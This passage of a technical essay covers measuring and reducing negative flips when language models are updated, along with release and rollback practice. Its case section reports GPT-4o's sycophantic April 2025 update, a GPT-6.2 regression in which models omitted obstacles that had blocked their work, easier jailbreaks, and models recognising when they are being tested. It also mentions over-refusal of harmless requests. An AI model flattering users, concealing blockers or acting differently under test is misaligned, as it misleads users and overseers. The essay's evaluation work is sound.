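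Most of the earlier studies that Harmon and colleagues list found high forgetting, often after training on several tasks in a row. Harmon and colleagues conclude that research on continual learning uses setups unlike the ones developers use to train models. Selection may explain part of the gap, since developers adjust the data and settings and then publish the models that turned out well, so a team's first attempt at an update could cause more forgetting.

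The setup in the fourth row is closest to fine-tuning on refined outputs because it starts from a finished chat model and uses a small dataset. Its low forgetting is encouraging, but the tests were all multiple choice, and MMLU scores barely reflected the damage in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

Some of the measured forgetting was a change of format. When Harmon and colleagues read individual answers, they found that one family of code models replied with a number instead of an option's letter if the options contained numbers. Other code models put their answers inside Python programs. Both lower the score as if the model had forgotten the answer. A format change still matters to a customer whose software expects a letter, but more training on facts won't fix it. Telling format changes from lost knowledge requires reading the answers that flipped from right to wrong.

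### Penalising flips during training

Baseline data reduces flips by keeping the model close to π0 overall. Several researchers have tried to protect only the answers that π0 got right, so that the model can still change the wrong ones.

Yan and colleagues called their version focal distillation. It adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

Σ [α + β · 1(old model is right on example i)] · D(new outputs, old outputs)

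Here D measures the distance between the two models' outputs, α is a weight that applies to every example, and β is an extra weight for those the old model got right. On the image benchmark ImageNet, the penalty cut the NFR between two training runs from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the new model's error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. Giving the same examples more weight in the ordinary loss, without comparing outputs, reduced the NFR only to 5.7%, and increased it on a second dataset of plant and animal photos. Averaging the outputs of many networks gave the lowest NFR, 1.7%, but needed about 16 times as many parameters.

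In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models. They studied what happens when a developer replaces the underlying model and retrains a LoRA adapter for each task, which is a larger change than a refinement cycle makes. When they moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but the NFR was 10.3%.

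The method continues training the new adapter on the task data. At each word, it checks whether the adapter's top choice is correct. If so, training moves the adapter's probabilities towards those of the ordinary updated model; otherwise, it moves them towards those of the old model. Only the new model runs in the finished product.

| Update and test | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy, MUSCLE | NFR, ordinary update | NFR, MUSCLE |
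|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.9 | 79.5 | 10.3 | 6.1 |
| Llama 1 to 2, mathematics | 33.1 | 36.7 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, mathematics | 48.2 | 50.7 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 78.0 | 77.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, mathematics | 30.0 | 27.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The first row shows the 40% reduction that Echterhoff and colleagues highlight. Much of it comes from higher accuracy, since a model with fewer errors has fewer chances to flip. If the relative NFR had stayed the same, the gain in accuracy would have lowered the NFR to 7.8%. That accounts for about three-fifths of the total fall. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines knowledge from the two models, but the extra training may also have helped.

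MUSCLE did little when the old model was much weaker than the new one. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems, and imitating it lowered the new model's accuracy by three points without preventing flips. MUSCLE worked best when the two models were close in quality, as they should be in a refinement cycle.

Echterhoff and colleagues also adapted the NFR to written answers by counting every new summary that scored lower than the old one on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference. By this count, 49% of dialogue summaries got worse when they updated Llama, although the average score rose slightly. MUSCLE reduced the figure to 41%. Many of these drops must be trivial, since even a harmless rewording moves the score. A team that scores long answers this way should set a minimum drop that counts as a flip and also report the average size of the drops.

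They also recommend tracking cases where both models are wrong but in different ways. Users learn to work around a familiar mistake, so replacing it with a new one can disrupt them.

### Flips in preference training

Preference training has no single right answer to compare with, so Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, had to define a flip differently. For PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, they compare the reward model's scores for the current model's answer and the original model's answer to the same query. A flip occurs when the original scores higher by more than a small margin ε. For DPO, a flip occurs when the model has become less likely than the original to give the preferred answer y:

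log π0(y | x) − log πθ(y | x) > ε

When either condition holds, FlipGuard adds an ordinary SFT loss on the better answer, with a weight of 0.005 or 0.01. Otherwise, preference training continues unchanged.

The next table shows how GPT-4 Turbo judged the DPO-trained models against the originals. A loss to the original model counts as a negative flip. The "uniform penalty" adds the same SFT loss to every example.

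| Dataset | Losses, DPO | Losses, uniform penalty | Losses, FlipGuard | Wins, DPO | Wins, FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 39.9% | 32.2% | 31.9% | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| Helpful and harmless chat | 32.2% | 36.0% | 28.3% | 50.0% | 44.1% |
| Summaries | 48.2% | 34.1% | 23.1% | 27.2% | 56.8% |
| Chinese values and safety | 53.6% | 41.9% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 51.4% |

FlipGuard reduced losses on all four datasets, but on the chat data it also reduced wins by six points. On general instructions, a penalty on every example did almost as well, so the selective part of the method mattered less there. The high loss rates for plain DPO suggest it was a weak starting point in these experiments, which left more room for improvement.

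FlipGuard also helped protect skills outside the preference data. DPO on the general instructions lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 39.9% to 5.5% without FlipGuard and to 24.7% with it. With PPO, accuracy was 34.6% without FlipGuard and 39.0% with it. However, reasoning scores on MT-Bench fell, while scores in most of its other categories improved.

In DPO, the preferred answer comes from the dataset. FlipGuard strengthens that answer rather than the one π0 would have given, so it doesn't directly protect untouched queries. A team using SFT on refined outputs could apply the same principle by limiting its KL penalty to baseline answers that π0 got right.

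### Averaging old and new weights

A team can also reduce flips after training by averaging each weight of the updated model with the same weight in π0:

θ = α θ_old + (1 − α) θ_new

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, tested this on a RoBERTa model that classified short texts. They simulated an update that added labelled data, then compared weight averaging with fresh training on all the data and with continued training from the old weights. Each cell gives accuracy, then the NFR.

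| Dataset | Old model | Fresh training | Continued training | Averaged with old weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-assistant requests | 81.8 | 83.4, 3.3 | 83.2, 2.8 | 83.4, 1.4 |
| Banking questions | 82.8 | 86.2, 3.0 | 86.3, 1.6 | 85.5, 0.8 |
| News articles | 85.0 | 88.0, 3.4 | 88.3, 2.4 | 88.0, 1.5 |

Averaging halved the number of flips from continued training on the first two datasets. On banking questions, it reduced a 3.5-point improvement by 0.8 points. Penalties during training, such as distillation from the old model, reduced flips about as much on two of the datasets, but the team would have to retrain the model to try each penalty strength, whereas averaging lets them try many values of α on one trained model. When Schumann and colleagues averaged 16 separately trained new models before averaging the result with the old one, the NFR on voice-assistant requests fell to 0.7%,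 but this took 16 times as much training.

Fresh training caused more flips than continued training on every dataset, though accuracy was almost the same. Restarting from earlier weights to clear out accumulated drift will therefore probably change more of the answers users rely on than continued training would, even if the restarted model is better.

Averaging the old and new weights works only if the models between them are also good. In Schumann and colleagues' experiment, continued training ended near the old weights, and loss stayed low all the way between the two. Fresh training ended three times as far away, and accuracy collapsed in between.

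Harmon and colleagues had little success when training had changed the weights much more, and they suspect that the old and new weights were too far apart. They averaged three 7-billion-parameter models with the checkpoints their developers had started from. Even a small share of the old weights made Qwen2.5-Coder worse and the reasoning model OpenThinker3 much worse. An earlier OpenThinker model improved slightly overall but still forgot a moderate amount. Harmon and colleagues also note that successful merging studies often combine eight or more models.

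An update on a few thousand refined outputs changes the weights much less than training those models did, so averaging is more likely to work there. Schumann and colleagues didn't test it on models that write text, and averaging corrected and uncorrected weights may bring back some of the original faults. Averaging takes little enough compute to try on any update, as long as the team tests the averaged model as thoroughly as a newly trained one.

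### Two OpenAI updates

The following two cases show how an update can make a product worse in ways that its main test results don't reveal, though neither is known to involve refined outputs.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

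The new version did well in automated tests of skills and behaviour, and in an A/B test with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. A/B tests also compare averages between different groups of users, so they can't count flips.

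By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night, OpenAI limited the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good, and to consider a trial phase for volunteers.

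OpenAI reported a regression when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. The models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). An average over all the alignment tests would have hidden this change. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's safety report for the release, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers the regression in a separate section called "Blocker Deception".

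OpenAI also adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests, after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes its finding that Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that such tests become more misleading as models improve, so equal scores may hide a decline. Tests built from real traffic are harder for a model to recognise than artificial ones, but they may not solve the problem.

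### A release procedure

A team can turn these methods into a fixed routine for every update. It starts with three test sets:

| Test set | What it contains | What the team checks |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | New queries with the same faults as the corrected ones | Whether the update fixed the fault, compared with fresh answers from π0 |
| Nearby | Queries that resemble the corrected ones in subject, wording or format, but that π0 answers well | Whether the correction spread too far |
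| Unrelated | A random sample of ordinary traffic, plus rare queries where errors are serious | Whether other behaviour changed |

The nearby set is the easiest to forget and often the most informative. If the corrections shortened answers about refunds, the set should include refund questions that need a long answer. If the corrections concerned safety, it should include harmless requests that look harmful, since over-refusal shows up there first.

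Freezing a test set means saving the queries, grading instructions, sampling settings and π0's answers, and keeping all of them out of the training data. The team should use different queries to choose the baseline share or the value of α. Otherwise it will pick the setting that happens to do well on the release test, and the result will look better than it should. Because users' questions change, the team should add a fresh sample of traffic from time to time and keep the old queries for comparison.

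Next, the team sets limits on flips before it sees any results. Suppose it allows the NFR on unrelated queries to exceed the rate at which π0 flips against itself by at most 1 percentage point. It tests 3,000 queries and finds 60 negative flips after the update and 45 between two runs of π0. The excess is 0.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.34. The update narrowly fails because the true excess could plausibly be as high as 1.06 points, even though the measured excess is only half the limit. With the same rates on 12,000 queries, the upper figure would be about 0.8 points and the update would pass.

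Under a single limit on regressions, a worse joke counts as much as a wrong medicine dose. For a short list of critical queries, the team can sample many answers to each and allow no confirmed failures. If the updated model gives a dangerous answer to a query 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one is 64% with 20 samples and 95% with 60.

The team also needs to limit the total change over several updates. If each update breaks half a percent of the answers that worked before, ten updates could break up to 5%, even if each passed its regression check. The team should therefore compare each candidate with the first released version as well as the latest one.

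Someone should then read the flipped answers. Reading 60 takes an afternoon and can separate real errors from format changes, grading mistakes and harmless variation. Reviewers may also notice problems that no test covers. Given the GPT-4o case, a reviewer's sense that something is wrong with the model should be enough to delay a release until the team investigates. The team should run all these checks on the exact model and system prompt it plans to release, since changes that pass separately can fail together.

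After the offline tests, the team can run the new model in the background on live traffic. Both models answer each query, but the user sees only π0's answer. Unlike an A/B test, this gives the team a pair of answers to each query, so it can count flips on current queries. It works less well later in a conversation, because the user is replying to what π0 wrote.

The team then gives the new model to a small share of users and increases the share in stages. Each stage has to be long enough to reveal a problem. Suppose the product receives 100,000 queries a day, 1% of them go to the new model, and users report one failure in 20. A failure that affects one query in 1,000 then produces an average of one complaint per 20,000 queries. The team would have to wait about 60 days at the 1% stage, or six days at 10%, for a 95% chance of receiving even one complaint. Complaints alone are too slow, so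 graders should also review a sample of the new model's live answers.

Before the release, the team decides which results will trigger a return to π0, and it keeps π0 ready to serve throughout, with its original system prompt and settings. A temporary instruction in the system prompt can limit the damage during the switch, as it did at OpenAI. Rolling back also restores the faults that the update fixed, so if the problem is mild, the team may prefer to try a larger share of the old weights. In either case, it should add the queries that exposed the problem to the frozen test sets, because the next update will probably use much of the same training data.
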